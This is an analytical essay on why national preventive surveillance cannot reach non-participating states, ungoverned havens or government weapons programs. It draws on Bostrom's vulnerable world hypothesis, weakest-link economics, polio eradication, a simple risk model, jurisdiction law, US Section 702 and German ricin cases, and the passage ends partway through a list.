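# Jurisdictional gaps and state weapons programs as limits on national preventive surveillance

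## What national preventive surveillance is and which actors it cannot reach

In national preventive surveillance, a state monitors the people in its territory to detect and stop catastrophic misuse while someone is still preparing it. Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a technology to cause mass death or comparable damage. Ordinary policing does much of its work after a crime and relies on the fear of punishment to keep crimes rare. A preventive system has to stop plots beforehand, because a single successful one could kill millions and some plotters do not care whether they are caught.

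A state can watch and arrest people only where it has both the authority and the practical ability to do so, which is generally inside its own borders. No higher body monitors the state's own ministries and laboratories. These limits matter because the danger may come from private citizens of well-run countries, but also from people elsewhere and from governments.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the fullest case for preventive surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (*Global Policy*, 2019). Earlier writers had discussed the underlying idea, but the scientist Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), calls Bostrom's treatment the first in-depth analysis he knows of.

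### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization moves far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent is more than double the share of the population killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined.

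The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

- Limited capacity for preventive policing. No state can watch and intercept people reliably enough to rule out, in practice, illegal acts by individuals or small groups on its territory, even acts that almost the whole population abhors.
- Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no dependable way of solving coordination problems between states, least of all where vital security interests are at stake.
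- Diverse motivations. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls the condition "semi-anarchic" because he treats anarchy as a matter of degree and finds some of it both among states and within them. No government has authority over states, and even capable states fail to prevent all rape and murder. The lack of control within states is tolerable as long as individuals can do only limited damage.

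Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, and places real opinions on a continuum between the two. He also points out that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns every technology people might one day invent. The strength of the case for preventive surveillance therefore depends on how probable one thinks a black ball is.

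### Easy nukes and safe first strikes

Building an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of fissile material, which is very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had found that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough to make one. Secrecy would have failed, because other scientists would have made the same discovery. Governments could have banned glass and seized batteries, but pieces of glass would have remained everywhere. Sooner or later, extortionists, nihilists and people who were merely curious would have destroyed many cities.

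"Easy nukes" is Bostrom's example of a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. Bostrom finds it plausible that this residual, the people no threat can deter, includes more than one person in a million, which is more than eight thousand people in a world of eight billion. How easy the technology has to be depends on how much harm one use does. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to make a single small bomb. But if the same effort could produce a pathogen that kills billions from one release, civilization would probably not last long, because only one such group would have to succeed.

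Making people less destructive would reduce Type-1 risk only slightly. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut this risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to cause devastation with a future technology, and he spreads his uncertainty evenly over several orders of magnitude. Halving their number lowers it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the uncertainty spans three to six orders, the halving would prevent devastation in roughly 5 to 10 percent of cases. Restricting materials also fails when the ingredients are already widely available. The remaining option for Type-1 risk is to catch people while they are preparing to cause devastation.

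Bostrom's other main example, a "safe first strike," involves no fanatics. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union built up arsenals that peaked at about 70,000 warheads. Many strategists credit the eventual stability to second-strike capability, the assurance that a country could retaliate after absorbing an attack. Missile submarines supplied much of that assurance because an attacker could not find them all. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches very hard to detect, the side that struck first would have come through relatively unscathed, and each government would have had reason to attack for fear that the other was about to. This is a Type-2a vulnerability, a technology that gives powerful actors both the ability to devastate civilization and an incentive to do it. There may be only a handful of these actors, most of them states, and quite ordinary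 motives are enough for them to act.

The typology also includes two types of vulnerability that do not require anyone to intend a catastrophe, so they are less relevant to surveillance aimed at plots. In a Type-2b vulnerability ("worse global warming"), a great many actors each do slight damage that adds up to devastation. In a Type-0 vulnerability ("surprising strangelets", after a hypothetical physics accident), a technology carries a hidden risk that its users discover too late.

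### The High-tech Panopticon and the two missing capacities

Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive policing against Type-1 threats might look like, and deliberately gives its parts Orwellian names. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that continuously upload encrypted video and audio. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and relays suspicious footage to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer over an audio link or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have adequate sensors. Software blurs intimate body parts, and machines and human overseers watch the officers for abuse.

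He calculates that monitoring the entire world population, at about $140 per person per year, would cost less than 1 percent of world output. The estimate assumes worldwide coverage, which funding alone would not secure in a country whose government objects. He writes that even within a state's own borders, whether monitoring would work depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether an observer can tell them apart from conduct the state does not want to forbid. He thinks a state that made full use of existing technology could plausibly stabilize "a considerable chunk" of the Type-1 range.

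Bostrom says of surveillance as a general remedy that "on its own it is not sufficient". Two governments that perfectly control everything within their borders can still face each other in a safe first strike situation, with the same incentives as before. He therefore distinguishes two missing capacities. One is policing within states that can stop any individual or small group, including people whom no penalty deters. The other is governance between states that can secure cooperation on vital security matters, even from governments with strong reasons to cheat or stay out. Some vulnerabilities call for only one of these, but a pathogen that any small group could make would call for both, because some governments might decline to police their populations, and Bostrom holds that even one such government would be unacceptable.

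Strengthening the first capacity without the second could do harm. Bostrom observes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on the modern state's power to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. He allows that better surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify, but finds it equally plausible that it would worsen Type-2a vulnerabilities as long as states lack reliable ways to settle disputes.

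Bostrom offers a *pro tanto* reason for governments to build the Panopticon, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, and does not recommend that they build it. He warns that surveillance could help despots survive rebellion and pressure everyone else to conform, and that a captured world government might permanently end political progress. He leaves it to others to weigh these dangers against the benefits. Critics can miss this qualification. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, referred to his "plan" as a one-size-fits-all antidote. When a commenter objected, its author conceded that the wording was loose, but added that the essay elsewhere describes the argument as *pro tanto*. Nielsen understands the qualification but still doubts that any benefit would justify the harm. He suspects that there are other solutions, and asks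 whether designers could build a surveillance system that increases liberty while suppressing catastrophic risks. Such a system would still need a government willing to install it.

### Three gaps that national monitoring leaves

International law already distinguishes private plots from government projects. UN Security Council *Resolution 1540 (2004)* defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". It requires every state to withhold support from such actors when they seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to outlaw their attempts, and to keep control of the relevant materials. It does not require mass monitoring, but a state that rejects mass monitoring must still outlaw and police the plots.

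A non-participating state is one that refuses to operate the monitoring a preventive scheme requires, or lacks the means to do so. A state may refuse without ill will or disorder, as in Bostrom's example of a country with otherwise admirable institutions that values personal freedom too highly, or whose constitution protects privacy. The Security Council recognized in the same resolution that some states would lack the means to meet even its more modest demands on their own, and it invited other states to help them.

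A haven is territory where people can prepare catastrophic misuse because the authorities help them, tolerate them, cannot stop them or do not look. The term comes from counterterrorism, which usually defines it somewhat more narrowly. The US State Department's Office of the Coordinator for Counterterrorism, in *Country Reports on Terrorism 2008* (2009), defined terrorist safe havens as "ungoverned, under-governed, or ill-governed areas", together with non-physical spaces, where terrorists who threaten US security can organize, plan and raise funds. The department's report covering 2022, as summarized by the Washington Institute, a think tank, used nearly the same phrase for physical havens. That wording emphasizes weak government, but a capable government that shelters a group on purpose also creates a haven, probably one where the group can operate more easily.

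A state program is work on weapons of mass destruction that a government directs or protects. The people doing the work have official permission, so the government's monitoring cannot be expected to stop them.

The three gaps overlap only in part. A country that refuses mass monitoring but has competent detectives and strict laboratory rules is non-participating without being a haven. A government can also be willing to take part and still have a haven on its territory. The State Department's *Country Report on Terrorism 2018* called Libya's Government of National Accord "a reliable and willing U.S. counterterrorism partner" but said it could not extend its authority to many areas, where al-Qaeda and Islamic State affiliates kept refuges. And a state may take part in every common arrangement while it runs a weapons program. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance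 Concerns* reported a State Department finding that Russia keeps an undeclared chemical weapons program and that Russia, China and North Korea have failed to comply with the treaty against biological weapons. These are one government's allegations about others, but even if any one of them is wrong, joining a treaty or monitoring scheme does not establish what happens in a state's own laboratories.

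### One plot in four settings

The five-person team in Bostrom's pathogen example has some training, needs about a year, and intends a release that would kill on a vast scale. Only the place and the authorities change from case to case.

In a country with full monitoring, the state sees the five plotters meet, buy supplies and work. The difficulty is interpreting this activity, since much of it may resemble lawful research. If an officer recognizes the pattern, police have clear legal authority to enter the same day without asking anyone's permission. Other countries may see nothing of the plot, and their safety depends on how well this one detects and stops it.

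If the team moved to a country that had refused monitoring on privacy grounds, the police there would have as much power to arrest them as police in the monitored country, but would be less likely to know that they should. They would have to rely on informants, suppliers who become suspicious, court-approved wiretaps and luck. A monitored neighbor might notice a fragment of the plot, such as an order placed with one of its companies or a message to one of its residents. It could not act on this directly, because enforcement jurisdiction, the legal power to search, seize or arrest, normally stops at the border unless the other state consents. It could warn the local police, but much would depend on whether they took the warning seriously. If they habitually ignored such warnings, the country would be a haven as well as a non-participating state.

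In a third version, the workshop is in a region that the government claims but does not control. The government may have passed every monitoring law and may want the five arrested, but it has no sensors or police there. The people best placed to notice are neighbors and whichever armed group holds the area, and that group may protect the team, tax it or ignore it. The government still has the legal standing to invite others in. In Libya, for example, the United States carried out airstrikes in cooperation with the recognized government. But someone has to find the target before such a strike, and a small workshop is much harder to find than a training camp.

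Finally, suppose the five work in a government laboratory, under orders to develop a weapon their leaders want. The government knows all about the project. If the staff wear tags, the footage reaches officers who have instructions to leave the work alone, and the system may well help keep the project secret by exposing any employee who tries to warn outsiders. Only the government can halt the project from within, by changing its mind. Foreign intelligence services or inspectors might discover it, but their governments would then have to persuade, pressure or attack a state, which is very different from arresting five people. Domestic monitoring becomes useful again if one of the five decides to take material out for his own purposes, because he is then no longer acting under the state's authority and his government has every reason to stop him.

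## Whether one country outside the system is enough to defeat it

Suppose that every country but one monitors its population as closely as the Panopticon would allow, and that the five plotters live in the remaining country or can get there. Bostrom calls that single gap "unacceptable" if one malicious use of a biotechnology could start a pandemic that kills billions. He would accept other safeguards instead of continuous surveillance if they prevented malicious use with virtually perfect reliability. He compares a state that offers neither to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, but considers the danger to the rest of the world far greater.

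Some critics of surveillance agree with him about the gap but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that if all countries cannot agree to take part, people would give up their privacy for a system that does not work. Monitoring that is not global does nothing about preparations in the countries outside it, and someone abroad may be able to trigger a disaster inside a monitored country. Plotters also have a reason to go wherever the police are least likely to catch them. Monitored countries could share what they learn about dangerous people, but these critics expect that to help only a little.

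Both positions depend on the same four premises:

- The harm crosses borders, so an attack prepared in one country can devastate others.
- One successful attack is enough to cause the devastation.
- People capable of the attack already live in unmonitored territory or can move there.
- Nothing else stops them there, whether technical difficulty, ordinary police work or defenses that limit the damage.

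Bostrom stipulates that his pathogen meets the first two conditions. The other two are empirical claims, which can be true to varying degrees.

### Weakest-link goods

Economists have a term for benefits that depend on whoever does least. A sea wall around an island keeps out only as much water as its lowest stretch allows, and a landowner who builds his own stretch higher than his neighbor's gains nothing from the extra height. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, trace the idea of such a weakest-link good to the economist Jack Hirshleifer and apply it to the control of infectious disease. If country *i* contributes an amount qᵢ, the level Q that every country enjoys is

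Q = min(q₁, q₂, …, qₙ)

Country *i*'s benefit depends on Q, but its cost depends on its own qᵢ. Doing more than the lowest contributor therefore costs money without increasing the benefit.

In *Why Cooperate?*, which Anomaly (2009) summarizes in a review, the economist Scott Barrett arranges shared benefits by how many countries must help provide them. At one end are benefits that one country can provide for everyone, such as deflecting an asteroid with a suitable missile. In the middle are benefits that depend on combined contributions. Slowing climate change, for example, does not require Monaco or Montenegro, because their emissions are too small to matter. At the other end is polio eradication, which fails if any country fails. Barrett infers that every country has a stake in the stability of every other, because a collapsed state can be the weak link.

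Where preventing catastrophic misuse falls in this range depends on how much damage one attack would do. If the damage is limited, every plot that a country stops is a gain, whatever its neighbors do. But if no one could recover from a single attack, the protection looks much more like the sea wall.

### Disease eradication as a test

Eradication campaigns are the best real test of the weakest-link argument, since they have needed the cooperation of every affected country and their results are on record. Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, sets out the condition for success. Let R₀ be the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. Vaccination makes a disease die out in a country once the immune share of the population reaches

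p = 1 − 1/R₀

For polio R₀ is about 6, so the vaccination threshold is about 83 percent. For measles R₀ can be more than twice as high, which puts the threshold above 90 percent. A disease is eliminated when it has gone from one country and eradicated when it has gone from all of them. If populations do not mix evenly across borders, eradication requires even the country with the lowest vaccination rate to reach the threshold, however high the world average is. Smallpox, for example, returned to Botswana from South Africa after Botswana had eliminated it.

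The smallpox campaign met the condition everywhere, which proves that a weakest-link good is attainable. Earlier campaigns against hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria had all failed. Barrett puts the benefits of smallpox eradication at about 90 times the costs. Even so, the World Health Organization (WHO) approved the initial budget by a margin of only two votes, and during the first seven years all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. D. A. Henderson, who led the campaign, thought it had succeeded "by only the narrowest of margins". Governments were slow to pay for a campaign that harmed almost nobody's interests and required no permanent change in how they ruled, and a worldwide surveillance scheme would require much more of them.

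Polio is close to eradication. Cases of wild polio have fallen by 99.9 percent since 1988, according to Sentinel Assam's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026). In 2015 a global commission certified the eradication of one of the three wild types, the first human pathogen eradicated since smallpox, according to Patel and Cochi's *Addressing the Challenges and Opportunities of the Polio Endgame* (2017). A second followed in 2019. The last, type 1, persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Annual cases fell to 6 in 2021, rose to 99 in 2024 and fell to 52 in 2025, according to WHO's *Polio Global update* (2026). By late October 2026 there had been 48 more, 42 in Afghanistan and 6 in Pakistan, according to VOA's *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan* (2026). Pakistan's count had reached 11 by the start of December, according to IANS's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case in 2026 from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa*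 (2026), which brought the two countries' total to at least 53, more than in all of 2025.

The obstacles are concentrated in a few places. The National's *Polio funding cuts and war threaten 40-year effort to wipe out disease* (2025) quotes WHO's director of polio eradication, who blamed insecurity and poor access in parts of the Afghan-Pakistani borderlands, and vaccine hesitancy and limited access to households in southern Afghanistan. The Taliban banned house-to-house vaccination in September 2024, so vaccinators there now work from mosques and other fixed sites. Within two days in November 2026, gunmen in Pakistan kidnapped four polio workers and killed two police officers who were on their way to guard a vaccination team.

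Polio can spread from these pockets to other countries. WHO recorded one wild case outside the endemic countries in 2021 and eight in 2022, years after the virus had stopped being endemic anywhere else. It also crosses the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan, the last two endemic countries. Afghan officials attribute the latest rise to refugees returning from Pakistan, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026), but Pakistan's own count was falling at the time, and the vaccination ban could also explain the rise. Arab News' *Pakistan to launch last nationwide polio vaccination campaign of this year* (2026) describes how the two governments now hold their vaccination campaigns at the same time.

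Polio therefore supports the claim that a few unreachable districts can block a worldwide goal for decades. It also shows how much an incomplete effort can achieve. Most countries have no wild polio, because a country that vaccinates protects its own children, and each case prevented avoids a separate harm. But if one release of a pathogen kills billions, cutting the number of releases from a thousand to one would still leave billions dead.

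In other ways eradication is the easier task. Polio can disappear from a country even if about a sixth of its people lack immunity, but watching most people does not similarly protect against those who are not watched. Unlike a virus, a plotter may also seek out the country with the weakest police. After the last case of a disease, countries can stop vaccinating and keep the benefit forever. Monitoring would have to continue for as long as the technology remained dangerous, because new people capable of catastrophic misuse would keep appearing.

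### Why the last country may hold out

Barrett shows that countries do not always have enough incentive to eradicate a disease, even though eradication is a weakest-link good, meaning that every country loses if any one of them falls short. As other countries eliminate the disease, fewer infections reach the last one, so it has less reason to eliminate the disease itself. Doing so would benefit the whole world, but the country weighs only its own share of the benefit against the full cost. In Barrett's model, the last country sometimes prefers to live with the disease even when eradication is worthwhile for the world.

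Surveillance could create a different incentive, because if monitoring elsewhere drives plotters into the last unmonitored country, that country becomes more dangerous and has more reason to join. But its government may believe that the plotters will attack somewhere else, or may value privacy more than its neighbors do. Caparrós and Finus show that when countries value a weakest-link good differently, voluntary contributions settle at or below the level that the least willing country would choose for itself. Raising contributions above that level requires transfers or some other bargain.

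Even identical players with identical interests often fail to cooperate. Caparrós and Finus describe laboratory games in which each member of a group picks a number from 1 to 7. The group does best if everyone picks 7, which earns each player 130 points. A player who picks 7 earns only 10 if anyone else picks 1, while picking 1 guarantees 70. Over repeated rounds, the average choice drops below 2 and the lowest settles close to 1. This caution is reasonable if players expect others to make occasional mistakes. In a group of eight, suppose each of the other seven picks 7 nine times out of ten and otherwise picks 1. A player who picks 7 then earns about 67 points on average, slightly less than the safe 70.

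The difficulty grows quickly with more participants. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had an independent 99 percent chance of meeting a monitoring standard, the chance that all of them met it would be about 14 percent. In laboratory experiments, groups do much better when they can exclude unreliable members and share the good among the rest. Countries tried a similar kind of exclusion with travel bans during the COVID-19 pandemic, but Caparrós and Finus doubt that it can work for long in a closely connected world. Exclusion would have to work without a lapse against a pathogen designed to spread.

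### An illustrative model of the remaining risk

A small model shows how much depends on whether plotters move. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose that attempts which would succeed without surveillance arise at an average rate of L per year. A share c of them begin in monitored territory. Of those, a share d relocate to unmonitored territory, which is displacement, the movement of a prohibited activity to where nobody is watching for it. Monitoring stops a share q of the attempts that stay. The rate of successful attacks that remains is

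R = L[(1 − c) + cd + c(1 − d)(1 − q)]

Inside the brackets are the attempts that begin outside the system, the ones that move outside it, and the ones that stay inside and get past the monitors. If attempts arise independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one success in T years is

1 − exp(−RT)

The model leaves out attacks by governments. With one otherwise successful attempt per decade (L = 0.1) and monitoring that stops 99 percent of the attempts within its reach (q = 0.99), the results are:

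| Share of attempts beginning in monitored territory (c) | Share of those that relocate (d) | Chance of a success in 10 years | Chance of a success in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no surveillance) | – | 63% | 99% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 6% | 26% |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 22% | 71% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 19% | 66% |
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 5% |

If no plotters relocate, protection grows roughly in proportion to coverage, and a small gap does limited harm. If a fifth of them relocate, they account for about three quarters of the remaining risk at 95 percent coverage. Raising coverage to 99 percent then lowers the 50-year risk only from 71 to 66 percent, because the same people can still move to whatever territory remains outside the system. If all of them relocate, R equals L at any coverage short of complete, and the monitored countries gain nothing.

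If the only country outside the system is a small one that would by itself produce a thousandth of the world's attempts, and nobody moves there, the 50-year risk is about 5 percent, almost the same as with full coverage. If a fifth of the plotters elsewhere move there, the risk is about 65 percent. Whether one country is enough to defeat the system therefore depends much less on its size than on how easily plotters from elsewhere can use it. The one-fifth figure is an assumption, and the evidence on how often people relocate comes from other kinds of crime and violence.

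Even monitoring every country may not be enough if the technology is easy to use. Suppose there were ten attempts a year that would succeed unless stopped, instead of one per decade. With every country monitored and q still at 0.99, one attempt in a hundred would get through. That is an average of one success per decade, and a 99 percent chance of at least one within 50 years. Reducing that chance to 5 percent would require stopping about 99.99 percent of attempts. Bostrom expects that without new controls the pathogen would probably destroy civilization "within a few years", which falls between these cases. If the average wait were two years, full coverage at 99 percent would leave a 22 percent chance of disaster over 50 years. His requirement of near-perfect reliability is therefore as demanding as his requirement that every state be included, and it may be harder to meet if the technology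 is easy enough.

### How far the premises hold

One nuclear bomb can ruin a city but not a civilization, and Bostrom thinks that even if bombs were simple to make, one person would find it very hard to carry hundreds of them undetected to hundreds of cities. For weapons whose harm stays local, the number of successful attacks matters more than whether there is at least one. With ten attempts a year for 50 years, the model gives 500 successful attacks without surveillance, about 124 with 95 percent coverage and a fifth relocating, about 30 with the same coverage and no relocation, and 5 with full coverage. At least one success is almost certain in every case, but 124 ruined cities is far fewer than 500. A monitored country can also search for bombs at its border, which is far easier than screening for infections.

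Unmonitored places may also have few people who can do the work. The share c counts attempts, and capable people are not evenly distributed. A district without reliable electricity or trained biologists can sustain polio, because the virus needs only enough unvaccinated children, but it would be a poor place to develop a new pathogen. The greater gap might be a rich country with excellent laboratories and strong privacy laws, though such a country would probably also have competent police. A team that relocates also has to find equipment, supplies and a place to work, and it leaves behind the people it relied on. If only one relocated team in ten finished, the 71 percent risk in the table would drop to 32 percent.

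This protection is weakest against the technologies that worry Bostrom most. A Type-1 vulnerability is by definition easy to exploit, and the less skill and equipment a weapon requires, the more places it can be made. For example, a bomb that needed only glass, metal and a battery could be made almost anywhere.

Unmonitored territory usually has some policing, too. L already excludes the attempts that ordinary police would have stopped, but warnings from monitored countries could help them stop more. If warnings enabled police in the outside countries to stop half of the attempts there, the 71 percent would fall to 47 percent. This would be a considerable gain, and a country could accept warnings without monitoring its own population, but its authorities would have to be willing to act on them.

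### Delay and defensive technology

In the model, the chance that some plot succeeds grows the longer the danger lasts, so incomplete coverage looks much better over 10 years than over 50. With 95 percent coverage and a fifth of plotters relocating, the 10-year risk falls from 63 percent to 22 percent. Coverage that would eventually have failed may therefore be enough if a defense or a better arrangement arrives within those 10 years.

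Bostrom observes that delaying a dangerous technology by even a month could matter when each month carries a significant risk and people are still developing defenses. He also describes an early period, perhaps several years, in which only specialists in a particular kind of laboratory could use a new biotechnology. Screening those specialists would reduce the risk noticeably and leave time for more lasting measures. A handful of countries could screen nearly all of them, because few other countries would have people with the dangerous skills. He warns, however, that countries do not coordinate such screening, so bad actors could "shop around" for lax rules. Existing controls also focus on samples of dangerous organisms, while the greater concern is increasingly information and technology, which cross borders more easily.

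Some of Bostrom's critics would rely more on defensive technologies, or "antidotes", than on policing. Cheap and effective vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems might make an engineered pathogen survivable. Blast-resistant buildings or more dispersed settlements could reduce the toll of easily made bombs. On this view, rapid progress on many fronts improves safety because it raises the chance that an antidote arrives before the danger or soon after it. That holds only if most dangers have an antidote, and faster progress also brings the dangers sooner. Bostrom prefers "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, such as outbreak monitoring and air filtration.

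Defenses can protect a country even when another country stays outside the surveillance system. A government can vaccinate its people or filter the air in its buildings without its neighbors' consent, and the protection works wherever the attacker prepared the attack. One country can also develop a vaccine that others then adopt. If defenses contained 90 percent of otherwise catastrophic releases, the 50-year risk in the model would be 39 percent without surveillance. Surveillance alone, with 95 percent coverage and a fifth of attackers relocating, leaves the risk at 71 percent. Using both would reduce it to 12 percent.

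Nobody knows whether defenses of that quality are possible. An attacker could choose a pathogen that existing vaccines do not cover, and a fast one could spread before manufacturers produced a new vaccine. Even effective vaccines may not reach everyone. Polio vaccines have existed for generations, and some children still don't get them. Bostrom thinks there may be no technology that can protect against nuclear weapons. In his account, the world stays vulnerable until people can afford to prevent unacceptable damage or the dangerous technology is lost, which may never happen.

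He replies that all these partial measures cover "only special subsets of scenarios, and might be temporary". He still recommends several of them as a starting point, including background checks for laboratory staff, better tracking of materials and equipment, and stricter checks on the customers of biotechnology suppliers, but he denies that they add up to a general solution. His reply is strongest when the danger has no end date. Over a century, the 71 percent risk becomes 92 percent, and even full coverage at 99 percent reliability, which leaves a risk of one in a thousand each year, would more likely than not fail within 700 years. The reply is much weaker for a danger that lasts ten years, and people rarely know in advance which kind they face.

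## What a state can detect and stop beyond its borders

A state can learn a good deal about what happens beyond its borders. Governments intercept foreign communications, warn each other about dangerous people, and order companies on their own soil to hand over data from abroad. Some companies also screen customers worldwide. A country that monitors its own population can therefore learn something about plots in a country that doesn't, even if it has no police there.

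### Making law, trying cases and making arrests

International lawyers divide a state's jurisdiction into three powers: its legislature makes law, its courts try people who break it, and its police search, seize and arrest. Krishnamurthy's *Anchoring Digital Sovereignty* groups the last two together, but this section separates them because a court can sit at home and try an act committed abroad, whereas police have to make the arrest where the suspect is.

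According to Krishnamurthy, a state may make laws about conduct abroad on four grounds: the offender's nationality, harm to the state's own people, a threat to its security or other key interests, and harmful effects on its territory. A country could therefore make it a crime for anyone, anywhere, to prepare a pathogen for use against its population. Enforcing that law is much harder than passing it.

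On 2 August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided on the high seas with a Turkish collier, the *Boz-Kourt*, which broke in two and sank. Eight Turkish nationals died. The *Lotus* continued to Constantinople, where the Turkish authorities asked the officer who had been on watch, Lieutenant Demons, to come ashore and give evidence. They then arrested him, and a Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law allowing it to try him.

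The Permanent Court of International Justice rejected that argument in 1927. It held that states have wide discretion to apply their laws and their courts' jurisdiction to people and acts abroad, unless a specific rule forbids it. But a state cannot enforce its laws abroad unless custom or a treaty permits it. Without that permission, it "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". Turkey complied with both rules because Demons came ashore in a Turkish port. If the *Lotus* had gone home to France instead, Turkey would have had the same claim to try him but could not have sent police there to arrest him.

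States sometimes break the enforcement rule. Israeli agents captured Adolf Eichmann, an organizer of the Holocaust, in Argentina in 1960. Lahmann (2021), in *On the Politics and Ideologies of the Sovereignty Discourse in Cyberspace*, cites two international lawyers who note that the UN Security Council treated the capture as a violation of Argentina's sovereignty. Israel still tried and executed Eichmann. A government that feared a pandemic might accept similar diplomatic consequences, but its agents would first have to find the plotters and reach them in time, without help from the local police.

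The law on remote surveillance is less settled than the law on making arrests abroad. Lawyers disagree about whether accessing a foreign computer to read data counts as forbidden enforcement. *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential expert statement of the law, holds that a cyber operation can violate another state's sovereignty, for example by damaging equipment or interfering with government functions. Britain's attorney general denied in 2018 that any such rule exists, and the US Defense Department's top lawyer took a similar but more cautious position in 2020. Lahmann also describes the American doctrine of "defend forward", which means disrupting hostile cyber activity at its source. This can stop some activity from a distance, but it works on computers and networks and cannot remove biological material from a laboratory.

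### Foreign signals intelligence

The best-documented program for watching people abroad operates under Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows the government to collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States with the help of internet and telephone companies. *2026 ASTR for CY2025* (2026), a statistical report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, describes the procedure. The attorney general and the director certify what kinds of intelligence they want, and a special court reviews the certifications, which last up to a year. The court has approved four topics: weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, foreign governments and, since April 2025, narcotics.

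Analysts then choose targets individually. For each telephone number or email address, they must explain in writing why they believe the user is a foreigner outside the country who is likely to have or communicate relevant intelligence. ODNI estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 in 2024 and 268,590 in 2023. Only 606 people were targets of the Act's stricter orders, which require a court to find probable cause and cover surveillance inside the United States and of Americans abroad. In this respect, American agencies can watch a foreigner overseas more easily than someone at home.

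The program is still far from mass monitoring. Even if every target were a single person, the 349,823 targets would be about one in 23,000 people living outside the United States. The statute does not permit bulk collection, so analysts need a reason to be interested in someone before targeting them. A plotter who has never attracted attention, the kind of person Bostrom's Panopticon is meant to catch, is not a target, though he may turn up in a target's messages.

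The program's legal basis is also uncertain. In April 2026 the House of Representatives voted 235 to 191 to extend Section 702 until April 2029, but on 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill (Banner and Backbone, *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*). The law expired that month. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that existing court orders allow collection to continue until 17 March 2027. *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that the attorney general, the director of national intelligence and the CIA director want a renewal before the new Congress meets in January, because that Congress would probably require more warrants for searches about Americans.

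Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified in November 2026 that the lapse of Section 702 had not substantially reduced collection. He still wanted a quick renewal, in case internet companies began refusing to comply. American agencies could still collect intelligence abroad by other means if Section 702 ended. But countries that rely on American warnings have an interest in whether Congress renews it, even though they have no vote on the decision.

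### From a foreign warning to an arrest

Germany has twice received such warnings about suspected plots to use ricin, a poison made from castor beans. In May 2018 a foreign intelligence service reported that a Tunisian living in Cologne had ordered castor beans online. Jamestown Foundation's *Foiled Ricin Plot Raises Specter of 'More Sophisticated' IS-inspired Attacks* credits an American service, which German media presumed to be the CIA, while other accounts credit a British one. Germany's domestic intelligence agency had already identified the man as a threat, thanks to a call to a public hotline. The agency's head said the call helped confirm its suspicions, according to AP's *Tip from public helped Germany foil ricin attack plot*.

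German authorities tapped the man's telephone and watched him around the clock, and police arrested him on 12 June. They found 84.3 milligrams of ricin, about 3,150 castor beans and bomb components. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2020, and his wife received eight years in 2021, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Ricin's Round Two*.

The second warning, reportedly sent by the FBI on 30 December 2022, led to a man in the town of Castrop-Rauxel. In early January police decided to enter his home at night because of a tip from an American security agency, the Belgian broadcaster BRF reported. They arrested the 32-year-old Iranian but found no toxins there. The case revived a German debate about dependence on American intelligence. The state's interior minister called on German authorities to use the internet better to detect possible attacks, according to the German broadcaster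 DW.

In both cases a friendly government acted within weeks. The same process can stall at any of six points when country A learns of a plot in country B:

1. Someone in A has to notice part of the plot. In Cologne it was an online purchase, but a plot with few links to the outside world may give A very little to notice.
2. A has to work out who the plotters are and where they live. The records that connect an account to a person may be with a company in B, which A cannot compel to produce them.
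3. A has to pass on what it knows. Its intelligence service may hold back to protect a source, or because it fears that officials in B will alert the suspects.
4. B's police have to take the warning seriously and have a legal basis for acting on it. German law makes it a crime to prepare a serious act of violence against the state. In a country without such a law, the police may have to wait until the plotters commit some other offense.
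5. B's police have to find and arrest the plotters before the attack. If the plotters have moved to country C, A must start again with another government.
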